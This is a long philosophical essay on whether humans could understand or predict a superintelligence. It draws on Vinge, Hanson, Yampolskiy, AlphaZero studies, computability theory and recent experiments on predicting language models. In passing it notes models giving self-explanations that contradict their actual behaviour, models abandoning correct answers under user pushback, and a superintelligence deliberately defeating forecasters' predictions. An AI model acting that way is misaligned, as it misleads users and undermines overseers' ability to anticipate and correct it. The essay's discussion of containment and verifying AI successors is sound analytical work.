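Vinge relied on his contrast between Mark Twain and the goldfish, and More quotes a version of it set in 1997 in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge still held this view eleven years later, in an interview that Orban (2024) published in the same work after Vinge's death. He said that he was more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people, and that a goldfish could not understand what he and his interviewer were doing that afternoon.

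The comparison is well chosen in that Twain and the goldfish get the same explanation, so the difference between them can't be one of information. It is less clear why the gap between humans and a superintelligence should resemble the gap between goldfish and humans, and Vinge's critics focused on this. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Vinge noticed that his earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, while these critics more often doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

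Hanson's own comment explained the goldfish's failure differently. Vinge seemed to assume that minds are ranked by level, and that no mind can understand one far above it. Hanson thought that understanding depended on whether a mind could grasp anything abstract at all. The theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and systems that can do only a few things. Goldfish have nothing like the general language that humans have. On this account, goldfish never crossed a threshold that humans crossed long ago, and any further concepts of mind that superhuman beings developed could be explained to people.

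Hanson (1998) also argued in *Incomprehensible Minds* that people can imagine many possible minds by combining the concepts that the sciences of mind have produced for describing humans, animals and computers. Someone who expects incomprehensible minds must believe that these sciences have missed the most important concepts, that no human could grasp them, and that creatures nobody can now imagine will take over before the world has got very far with the ones people can imagine. Hanson found this hard to believe, although he admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

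Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view. In a message of 7 September 1998, Hanson granted that higher technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from human ones.

Hanson's reply defeats the goldfish comparison as an argument. Nobody can explain anything to a goldfish, so its failure to understand one explanation is little evidence about a creature that understands many. But the reply doesn't show that there is only one threshold. Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds have general language and can ask questions and follow answers, but they still can't understand Maxwell's equations. Hanson could say that they only need a longer explanation, in smaller steps. Whether that would work depends on whether following every step of a thought is the same as understanding it.

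### What universal computation proves

The strongest argument that humans could understand any thought comes from the theory of computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a very simple machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. Alan Turing modelled this machine on a person working with pencil and paper, so a person with enough time and paper can also run any program.

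Sullivan used this against Vinge. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he complained that believers in an incomprehensible superintelligence rely on the Church–Turing thesis to build one as a computer program, and "then assume the result does something beyond Turing-completeness", which is the ability to run any program. He compared the difference between a human and a superhuman mind to the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, and a difference in kind to that between a computer and a wristwatch. He accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory. His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged human beings, and other sentient beings, can comprehend the same things, with the corollary that he might never know if he was wrong.

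The physicist David Deutsch developed a more ambitious version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". He argues that the brain is a universal computer, so it could run any program that another thinking thing runs if tools supplied enough speed and memory. Deutsch also thinks that the ability to create new explanations becomes universal all at once when a mind crosses a threshold. Number systems have a similar threshold. Tally marks soon become unmanageable, but ten digits whose values depend on their position can express any whole number. Deutsch concludes that humans can understand anything that anyone can, and he likens the belief that some explanations will always be beyond them to a belief in the supernatural.

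But people can run a program without understanding it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese and answers written questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling the characters. Searle wanted to show that computers don't understand what they process. Many philosophers reject that conclusion and say that the man, the rules and the room together understand Chinese. But few of them think that the man does, and Sullivan's argument puts humans in the man's position. If all 8.3 billion people split one second of an AI chip's work and each did one operation a second, they could in principle finish in about a day and a half. They would have the right output, but perhaps none of them would know what it was about.

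Deutsch's case therefore depends on how far human creativity extends, which the universality of the brain doesn't settle. A laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but only after someone installs it, and nobody can install a program in a brain. People acquire concepts by learning, and McGinn's closure is a limit on what they can learn. Deutsch's view that they can learn every explanation is a conjecture. The record supporting it is impressive, from atoms to curved spacetime, but it could only contain explanations that humans managed to find. His charge of supernaturalism doesn't apply to McGinn, who holds that consciousness has a natural explanation and that a different kind of mind might grasp it.

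Another weakness of the appeal to enough time is that understanding may come too late to help with prediction. One participant in the 1998 debate conceded that a detailed understanding of a superintelligence might be obsolete by the time humans reached it. He or she compared this to an old processor trying to break encryption keys that a much newer one changes every day, but insisted that it "would still be understanding". That may be enough for a philosopher, but it doesn't help anyone make a forecast. If a thought takes a human a million years to follow, nobody with a reason to follow it can do so in practice. Even immortality might not solve the problem. Vinge wrote that he could imagine living ten thousand years, but that to live a million he would have to become something much greater than he was.

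Boudry and colleagues are more hopeful, because people can extend their memory with writing, their reasoning with mathematics, and both by working with others. No scientist could model the Earth's climate unaided, but teams with computers do it. There is no obvious limit to the ways of combining such aids, so Boudry and colleagues ask anyone who calls a problem a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination would bring people closer to solving it. They expect progress to slow gradually near any limit rather than stop suddenly.

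Nobody could meet that standard, and nobody can show that some combination will always succeed, either. Superintelligence also raises a difficulty that the climate doesn't, because the best aid for understanding a superintelligence's thoughts may be another superintelligence. If only the machine on a team understands the thought, the team's success is hardly an example of human understanding.

### What grandmasters learned from a chess program

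Chess allows a small test because programs have played it far better than people for years. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game from the rules alone by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) compared the program's internal representations with concepts that human players use and found many strong correspondences. So a very different kind of mind can arrive at many of the same concepts if it works on the same problem. But searching for human concepts can't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that humans lack.

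In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for chess concepts that humans might not know. They searched the program's internal representations for patterns associated with its choice of one plan over another, and kept those that seemed new compared with human play and that another network could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the new concepts. After studying AlphaZero's choices in such positions, they did better on positions they had not seen. Schut and colleagues conclude that machines can help teach even the strongest human players.

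This is direct evidence against the simplest form of the comprehension premise. AlphaZero far surpasses every human at chess and had ideas that people apparently lacked, yet some people could learn some of them. Four grandmasters are a small sample, and they are among the few people able to learn such things. A more serious limitation is that Schut and colleagues selected the concepts for being teachable. Their method probably discarded many ideas that humans could not have learned, so the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. Chess is also a human invention, played on 64 squares with rules a child can learn, and a superintelligence would not limit itself to subjects that simple.

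The board game Go, where a program first beat a leading professional in 2016, provides evidence on a larger scale. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Professionals' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and they tried new moves more often. But players can imitate a program's move without knowing why it is good, so better play is weaker evidence of understanding than the grandmasters' success in unfamiliar positions.

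### Proofs that people can check but not understand

In mathematics, people sometimes know that a proof is correct and still don't understand why the result is true. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to find out how far one can colour the whole numbers red and blue without giving all three members of any triple the same colour. They found that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof took up about 200 terabytes. Other programs can check it, but a human reader can learn from it only that every colouring up to 7,825 fails, not why the limit falls there.

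With proof assistants such as Lean, this kind of checking has become routine. Someone writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and the software verifies that every step follows logically. A mathematician who trusts the software then only has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the proof makes no illegitimate assumptions. AI programs can also write Lean proofs, so people may know that a result is correct long before they know whether its proof contains an idea they can learn and use elsewhere.

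Such a proof is not closed to humans in McGinn's sense, because each step uses logic that humans devised and a reader can trace the definition of every new concept back to familiar ones. The obstacle is usually size. If a proof were so long and had so little structure that nobody ever understood its main idea, people would have what Vlerick and Boudry describe, a true representation without an intuitive grasp of it. They could still use the theorem, as engineers use mathematical results whose proofs they haven't read.

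This kind of checking would help much less with a superintelligence's plans. A mathematician can write down exactly what a theorem claims and use the rules of logic to check whether the proof establishes it. But nobody can state in Lean everything that matters about a plan to reorganise an economy, and logic alone can't show that the plan will work, because that also depends on facts about the world.

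### Imagining a life and predicting it

Part of the appeal of the comprehension premise comes from a different inability, that of imagining what some experiences feel like. Nick Bostrom separated the two in his 1998 comments on Vinge. Suppose people knew that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. They might be unable to imagine what those pleasures would feel like. Bostrom agreed that posthumans, the far more capable successors of present humans, could in this sense be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. But he denied that this would stop unenhanced humans from usefully predicting much of what posthumans did, or even some of how they thought.

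People can sometimes predict an animal's behavior without being able to conceive of its experience. McGinn says that a man born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red, and that no human can conceive of what it is like for a bat to find its way by echoes. Zoologists can still predict that a hunting bat will call faster as it approaches an insect, from about ten calls a second to well over a hundred. They can do this because they know what the bat learns from the echoes and what it is trying to catch.

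As a novelist, Vinge struggled largely with imagining, which a forecaster doesn't need to do. But the bat is an easy case because the zoologist is much cleverer than the bat. A superintelligence can find moves that a forecaster would never have considered, even if humans could learn every concept behind them.

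## Whether predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart

A person could learn every concept behind a superintelligence's plans and still be unable to predict its next move. The engineers who built Deep Blue were in that position. Humans could understand everything in the program, which searched through possible continuations of the game and scored the resulting positions by rules the engineers had chosen. But the engineers couldn't predict its moves, or any of them could have beaten Kasparov by playing the moves they predicted.

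The usual argument for the action premise therefore has little to do with comprehension. The premise is that whoever cannot think a mind's thoughts cannot predict its actions. Deep Blue's engineers could think its thoughts, at least one at a time, but they couldn't predict its moves because they couldn't choose moves as well as it did. If this argument is sound, it supports the narrow claim even if humans can understand everything a superintelligence thinks.

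### The argument from chess

Let $S(x)$ be the move that a chess program makes in position $x$, and let $P(x)$ be the move that a person predicts. If $P(x) = S(x)$ in every position, the person can play $P(x)$ each time and win as often as the program would. So if the person wins less often than the program, $P(x)$ must differ from $S(x)$ in at least one position. This is Vinge's Principle applied to chess. The argument is valid however either player thinks.

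The principle began as a rule about fiction. *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on artificial intelligence, gives Yudkowsky's wording: characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Novelists can get around this by spending a month on a reply that the character makes in a second, or by arranging the plot so that the character's wild guess turns out to be right. A forecaster may have the extra time, but can't arrange events to make a guess come true.

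Careful versions of the principle allow exceptions. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it only to domains too complicated for perfect play, and the chess example is about people predicting without a machine's help. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that the principle may fail in a very simple, closed domain, because people may already know the best way to play, which a smarter agent can't improve on.

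### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned the principle into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence in general. In *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
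3. That makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof works only if "accurately" in the opening supposition means predicting every decision without error, because someone who predicted just most of them could not make all the same decisions. It therefore shows that the person will get at least one decision wrong, which rules out a success rate of 100 percent but not one of 99 percent.

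Yampolskiy mostly keeps to this. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict a smarter system's specific actions, but he allows that statistical prediction could do better than chance. He also thinks there is a general limit to how accurate such predictions can be, especially for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar domain. That may be true, but the proof doesn't establish any limit below perfect accuracy.

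Perfect predictions of a superintelligence would make the predictor equally smart only if they came from the predictor's own reasoning, arrived in time to be used, and covered everything the superintelligence does.

Anyone with a laptop can predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it. If both copies search to the same depth, each on a single processor, they will normally choose the same move. The laptop's owner can then play as well as the program by using the copy, without learning anything about chess or becoming as smart as the program. The same method would work on a superintelligence if someone had a copy, enough hardware, and all the information that the original was receiving. But running the copy would be risky because it would also be a superintelligence.

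A predictor also doesn't need to reproduce an agent's reasoning if the agent announces its plans. Passengers predict when a train will leave by reading the timetable, although few of them could have drawn it up. If a superintelligence said that it would build a power station in a certain valley by June, people could predict the power station without understanding the engineering. They wouldn't have to be as smart as the superintelligence, as long as they knew that it was honest and able to do what it said.

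A reader of Arbital's entry on the principle objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its computations by hand, and concluded that the principle applies to such programs only under time constraints. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need a century to retrace 16 seconds of its search, and more than eleven centuries to retrace the three minutes it might spend on a move. The prediction would be correct but would come too late to use in a timed game.

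That exception is real but rarely helpful, because a forecast has to come before the event. It also shows that the principle applies even to Vinge's weakly superhuman mind, which has only human thoughts, because people would still be unable to predict its moves in time.

Predicting some of a chess program's decisions requires hardly any skill. A player whose king is in check sometimes has only one legal move, and then a beginner who knows the rules can predict with certainty what even the strongest program in the world will play. Many other moves are nearly forced, such as recapturing a queen.

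A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could play better. If the child has two in a row with the third square open, the child can predict that the superintelligence will block unless it can win at once. But the child can't predict its opening move, because all nine squares lead to a draw if both sides play well. So being as good as an opponent isn't enough to predict all its moves. Chess grandmasters of equal strength also often surprise each other. Even something with no intelligence can be unpredictable, such as a fair coin.

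Predictions also have to cover different fields. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* says that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. Someone who predicted all the program's moves would match it only at chess. A superintelligence exceeds humans in nearly every field, so there would be few fields where people could rely on knowing what it won't do. Still, someone could predict all its decisions in 99 fields out of 100 and be less smart than it overall, without contradicting the proof.

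### Predicting most of the moves

Suppose someone has probability $p$ of correctly predicting each of a program's moves, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game is $p^{40}$, which is about 0.13 if $p$ is 0.95.

| Share of moves predicted | Average mistakes in 40 moves | Chance of predicting all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 11.6 | about 1 in a million |
| 84% | 6.4 | about 1 in 1,000 |
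| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

The last column also gives a lower bound on how often the predictor could win by playing the predicted moves against an opponent that the program always beats, since the predictor would win whenever all 40 predictions were right. Vinge's Principle therefore limits partial accuracy, but only loosely. Someone who would win one game in a thousand against that opponent could still predict up to 84 percent of the program's moves, and someone who would win one in a million could predict up to 71 percent.

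These are upper limits, and a real person might do much worse. They also show that a predictor who is right 95 percent of the time may lose most games, because the remaining 5 percent can decide them. If any competent player would find 38 of the program's 40 moves, someone can predict all 38 without sharing what makes the program strong. In one position that Schut and colleagues showed their grandmasters, most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to c1 and prepared to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage. A predictor who expected the capture would have been wrong about only one move so far, but would have missed the whole plan.

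Mistakes also compound if the predictor is the one playing. A wrong move leads to a position that the program would have avoided, where knowing what the program usually does may no longer help.

The grandmasters' progress after studying AlphaZero's play shows that people can get better at predicting a program far stronger than they are. This progress also fits Vinge's Principle, because the grandmasters improved by learning to find better moves.

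### Experiments with language models

Yampolskiy suggested, as a rule of thumb for partial prediction, that the amount of surprise should be proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. Researchers have recently tested how well people and AI models can predict language models, and some of their results show the opposite pattern.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict how 18 models, including four of the predictors, would answer two-choice questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each predictor was given a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to another that differed in at most two features. Most of the predictors were weaker than the best models they predicted, but on average they were right 72.5 percent of the time about GPT-5.2 and 74.0 percent about Claude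 Opus 4.5. The smallest models were the hardest to predict. The predictors averaged 63.8 percent on Gemma 3 1B, although all five were much more capable than it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found a stronger version of this pattern using a predictor with no intelligence to speak of. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some about how likely something was and others about what to do. They then assumed that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all its answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the probability $p_j$ of a yes follows

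$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants fitted to earlier cases. To predict a decision in a new case, Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from the model's other answers and put it into the formula. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were much less accurate for weak models.

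A likely reason is that capable models are more consistent. A model that assigns a patient a 30 percent chance of kidney disease, and is instructed to test anyone above 20 percent, should order the test, but a weak model may not. Errors and inconsistencies are hard to foresee, so an agent that makes fewer of them is easier to predict in this respect. But the formula contains no medical knowledge and takes the probability from the model's own answers. Someone who had only the patient's records would have to work out what probability the model would assign, and the experiment doesn't show that this gets easier as models improve.

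These systems can also generate explanations of their answers. When Mayne and colleagues showed the predictors a model's explanation of its first answer, accuracy rose to 82.1 percent for GPT-5.2, removing about a third of the errors, and to 81.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Across models, however, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car drive on into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. Its answer changed to swerving when the researchers swapped the sexes, which contradicted that principle.

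People gained less from explanations in a study of an older system. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. The volunteers were right 61.4 percent of the time without explanations and 63.4 percent with them, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Without explanations, they got 82 percent right when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36 percent, worse than chance, when it altered an assumption behind the question.

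*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that two Qwen models' explanations did not help five models, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, predict how the Qwen models would respond to altered prompts. This was probably a harder test than Mayne and colleagues' tables of patients and employees, because the prompts were open-ended and the researchers had picked out unusual behaviour and mistakes.

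If prediction mainly required being as smart as the agent, a model should predict itself at least as well as a weaker outsider does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine evaluations of behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Each model saw the test questions and forecast its own rates. The correlation between forecast and behaviour was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.53. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, also predicted the models better than they predicted themselves when both had the same record of past behaviour (0.28 against 0.19), although it was older than several of them.

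All this counts against the idea that a predictor must match the agent's intelligence, but it is weak evidence about superintelligence. The experiments mostly involved short questions with a few possible answers, or average rates of behaviour. None tested people's forecasts of a system that far outclassed them at a long task. The average of other models is also a good guide partly because today's models resemble one another, and a superintelligence might not resemble any other model closely enough for this to work.

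### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some writers instead use the theory of computation to argue that AI is unpredictable. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Following Alan Turing's work of 1936, mathematicians can prove that no program solves it in every case. Suppose a program $H$ did. Someone could then write another program, $D$, which reads the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. $D$ then runs forever if $H$ outputs "stops", and stops if $H$ outputs "runs forever". When $D$ reads its own text, either output from $H$ is wrong, so $H$ can't exist.

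In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, provided some programs have it and others lack it. One such property is whether a program ever prints the word "attack". For any program, someone can write a second one that runs the first without showing its output, then prints "attack" if the first finishes. A detector that could always determine whether a program would print "attack" could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

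These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but they don't prevent anyone from knowing what a particular program will do. People can often ensure that a particular algorithm has certain properties without running it, although Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, whom Yampolskiy quotes, wrote that Turing and Alonzo Church had shown this to be impossible. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. Yampolskiy (2020) says in *On Controllability of AI* that people can fully verify a simple program for noughts and crosses from its source code.

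A proof of this kind doesn't have to predict individual actions. If a chess program checks every move against a correct list of legal moves before playing it, its programmers can know that it will never play an illegal move, even though they can't tell which legal move it will choose. Yampolskiy concludes from unpredictability that nobody will ever be able to make AI completely safe. He may be right, but the chess program shows that people can sometimes prove a system won't do something without being able to predict what it will do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) uses the halting problem to argue that no procedure can decide for every program whether it would harm humans. This leaves open whether people could decide it for a particular program.

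The theorems apply however intelligent the machine or its observer is. In 2024 volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which of the simplest computing machines, those with five internal states and two symbols, stop when they start on a blank tape. They also found a six-state machine with a program of only twelve instructions, and whether it stops depends on an unsolved problem in number theory. A superintelligence that ran as a program couldn't solve the halting problem either. Like Hawking's limit on what black holes reveal, this limit applies to every observer, so it isn't the kind that Vinge's argument needs.

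The halting problem doesn't apply to predicting the next move of a chess program with a clock, because the program always answers by a deadline and anyone can find its move by running it until then. Running it can take a lot of computation, however, and for some programs no other method is much faster. Stephen Wolfram named this property computational irreducibility, and even some very simple programs appear to have it.

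One part of the halting proof does suggest an advantage for a smarter mind. $D$ defeats $H$ because it learns the prediction and does the opposite. A toddler can do the same when a parent predicts aloud that the toddler will say no, but not when the parent writes the prediction down and hides it. A superintelligence might be able to work out the hidden prediction, and could then act differently if it gained something by surprising its forecasters. This would make it harder to predict in a conflict, but it would have no such reason to be unpredictable when it was cooperating with people or indifferent to them.

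### Which form of the narrow claim survives

The narrow claim is that nobody can reliably predict a superintelligence's specific actions. Vinge's Principle makes a good case for this if "reliably" means without ever being wrong. The case applies to people who must predict an action before it happens, without a machine's help, in a field where the superintelligence is better than people and people don't already know the best action. Those conditions would probably hold for much of what a superintelligence did.

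If "reliably" means being right most of the time, neither Vinge's Principle nor the halting problem establishes the claim. People's success would depend on how many of the superintelligence's actions were obvious, how consistent it was, and whether it told them the truth about its plans. The action premise is false as a general rule, since Smolin and Wilder's formula predicts decisions without thinking. But a high success rate might be less useful than it sounds. In the AlphaZero example, a forecaster could have predicted every ordinary move and still missed the most important one.

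## Predicting the result without predicting the steps

Someone who failed to foresee AlphaZero's queen move could still have predicted that AlphaZero would win. This is a counterexample to the outcome premise, which is that anyone who cannot predict a mind's actions cannot predict their results. But the example comes from a game, where one program pursues one aim that everybody knows, and it is less clear how far the point extends beyond games.

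Yudkowsky worked out the idea in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor has no idea which way the car will go at each junction, but is confident of arriving in time for the flight. The visitor doesn't even need to know where the drive starts, because the forecast would be the same from the other side of the city, even though the turns would be completely different.

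The passenger's method is an odd way to predict something, because it gives the destination and nothing about the route. An astronomer who wants to know where Mars will be next year usually starts with the planets' present positions and calculates forward. Some problems have a shortcut. If a coin starts on heads and turns over every minute, you can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining a hundred turns. But the same shortcut also tells you what the coin will show at any minute along the way, such as the 37th.

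Yudkowsky also used the idea to explain what it means to believe that one chess player is better than another. He was too weak a player to tell Kasparov's moves from a lesser grandmaster's, so he would have guessed the same move for either player in any position. His belief that Kasparov was better affected only his forecast of who would win.

Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure of a smarter agent's next action while being more confident of the result it will reach. The more someone trusts a chess program's strength, the surer they are that it will win and the less sure they are of its next move. Only the greater confidence in the result seems to hold generally, since the most capable language models were often easier to predict than weak ones.

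Some of Yudkowsky's readers were unimpressed. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that someone who knew the chance of each bounce could work out from those chances alone that the ball would fall. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he will win, because the forecaster also has to know that he is trying to.

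A thermostat is a better comparison. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The reader who raised this example thought there was nothing mysterious about it, since a control system adjusts its actions to keep the result the same. A thermostat is much less intelligent than its owner, so an agent's results can be easier to predict than its actions even if it isn't very clever, as long as it can overcome whatever would otherwise prevent the result.

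### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Suppose that someone playing against Deep Blue writes down, before each of its moves, how likely they think each legal move is. These probabilities can be quite vague, such as 5 percent for each of 20 legal moves. Arbital then describes a hypothetical player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the person's probabilities for Deep Blue. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) used the same thought experiment earlier, with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue.

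In any position, the person's forecast for RandomBlue's next move is the same as for Deep Blue's. But the person expects to lose to Deep Blue and may well expect to beat RandomBlue.

Suppose there are five plausible moves at every turn and one of them loses the game. The person knows this but can't tell which one it is, so they assign each move a probability of 20 percent. RandomBlue has an 80 percent chance of avoiding the losing move each time, so its chance of avoiding it 40 times in a row is $0.8^{40}$, or about 1 in 7,500. Deep Blue can usually tell which move loses. If it plays the losing move only once in a thousand turns, it has a 96 percent chance of avoiding it all 40 times.

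A surprising move also means something different from each player. Suppose Deep Blue could make a move that looks like a blunder, and the person thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is brilliant. Deep Blue will certainly play the move if it is brilliant, but will play it only once in 10,000 times if it is a blunder.

| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it plays the strange move | 1.01% | 1.01% |
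| Chance that the move is brilliant, before anyone plays it | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the move is brilliant, once it has played it | 99% | 1% |

If Deep Blue plays the strange move, the person should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue rated that move above all the others and probably found something the person missed. If RandomBlue plays it, the person can expect to win sooner, because RandomBlue chose it at random and the person had good reason to think it was bad.

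In chess, the two forecasts can differ only because the person cannot work out all the consequences of what they know. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* explains that chess involves no chance and no hidden information once the game has begun, so every position is already a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. Someone with unlimited computing power and a copy of Deep Blue's program would know its move in every position and give that move a probability of 100 percent, so RandomBlue would always play the same move as Deep Blue. An ordinary person can't do this. If they could follow their own move probabilities through every possible game, they would find that those probabilities described a player who kept blundering, even though they believe Deep Blue will win.

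One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined asking Kasparov himself how likely he would be to make each move in every possible position, then building a player that picks its moves at random with those probabilities. This player would be extremely strong, though Kasparov might still beat it. If Kasparov were clever enough to solve chess, the two would be equally strong. The gap in strength between an agent and its random copy therefore depends on how much the forecaster knows, as well as on how good the agent is.

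Outside chess, even a forecaster with unlimited computing power may be able to predict the result but not the steps. Suppose the drive to the airport has only one junction and the passenger has no map. The passenger thinks a left turn and a right turn are equally likely, whether the driver knows the way or will toss a coin. But a driver who knows the way will always reach the airport, while one who tosses a coin will reach it half the time. The passenger could not work out the correct turn with any amount of calculation. Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested treating creative surprises in the same way, as cases where one side has information that the other lacks. A superintelligence would probably both know more than its forecasters and calculate better.

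### How sure the forecast can be

Chess federations compute Elo ratings from players' past results. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

This gives 0.5 for equal players, about 0.76 for a gap of 200 points and 0.99 for a gap of 800. Suppose the stronger player in a match with an 800-point gap has five plausible moves at each of 40 turns, and a forecaster has no idea which is best. There are $5^{40}$ possible sequences of moves, or about $9 \times 10^{27}$, so the forecaster has practically no chance of predicting the whole sequence. But they can still be about 99 percent sure that the stronger player will win, if draws are rare.

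A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. The forecaster has about 93 bits of uncertainty about the stronger player's moves but, if no game ends in a draw, only about 0.08 bits about the result.

The formula contains nothing about chess. It works because both players have played many games against opponents whose strength is known. A new superintelligence would have no such record, so forecasters would have to rely on the records of weaker systems or on what they knew about its design.

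### Trusting a successor

Deep Blue's programmers wrote the procedure it used to choose moves, so they knew before its first game that it would try to win. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued more generally that people might be able to inspect a smarter agent's design and predict the consequences of running it, even though they couldn't predict its exact actions.

An AI system that designs its own successor has the same problem as Deep Blue's programmers. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) considers how such a system could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The problem also comes up without a successor. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player can't know in advance what those thoughts will be, or it wouldn't need to have them,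 but it must expect them to help it win.

The system therefore has to approve its successor without a list of what the successor will do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the rule that a designer should mention a successor's actions only inside quantifiers, which are logical expressions such as "for every" and "there is". The designer doesn't try to prove that the successor will take some particular action $b$. It tries to prove

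$$\text{for every action } b:\quad \text{Takes}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b)$$

where the arrow means "only if". For a chess program that checks every move against a list of legal moves, this kind of proof is easy, because the programmers understand the whole check. It is harder if the successor has to work out for itself whether an action is safe.

The simplest approach is to build a successor that takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Suppose the designer and the successor both use the same mathematical theory $T$, and write $\Box P$ for "$T$ proves $P$". The designer knows that the successor will take $b$ only if $\Box\,\text{Safe}(b)$. To conclude that $b$ really is safe, it also needs

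$$\Box\,\text{Safe}(b) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b)$$

This looks trivial, since it means only that whatever $T$ proves safe is safe. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$, then $T$ already proves $P$. (The theorem covers any theory that includes basic arithmetic and has proofs a computer could check.)

Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that $T$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$ but doesn't prove $P$. Then adding "not $P$" to $T$ gives a consistent new theory. The new theory proves "not $P$", so it proves that $T$ doesn't prove $P$. But this amounts to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed is impossible.

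If the designer could prove in $T$ that the successor's proofs were trustworthy for every action, then $T$ would prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones. The designer could still prove that a particular action was safe and then trust the successor to take it. But it would have to do this for each action separately, which general statements were meant to avoid.

One way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory than the designer's, because a stronger theory can often prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But each successor would need a weaker theory than the one before, so a system that redesigned itself repeatedly would lose some mathematical strength each time.

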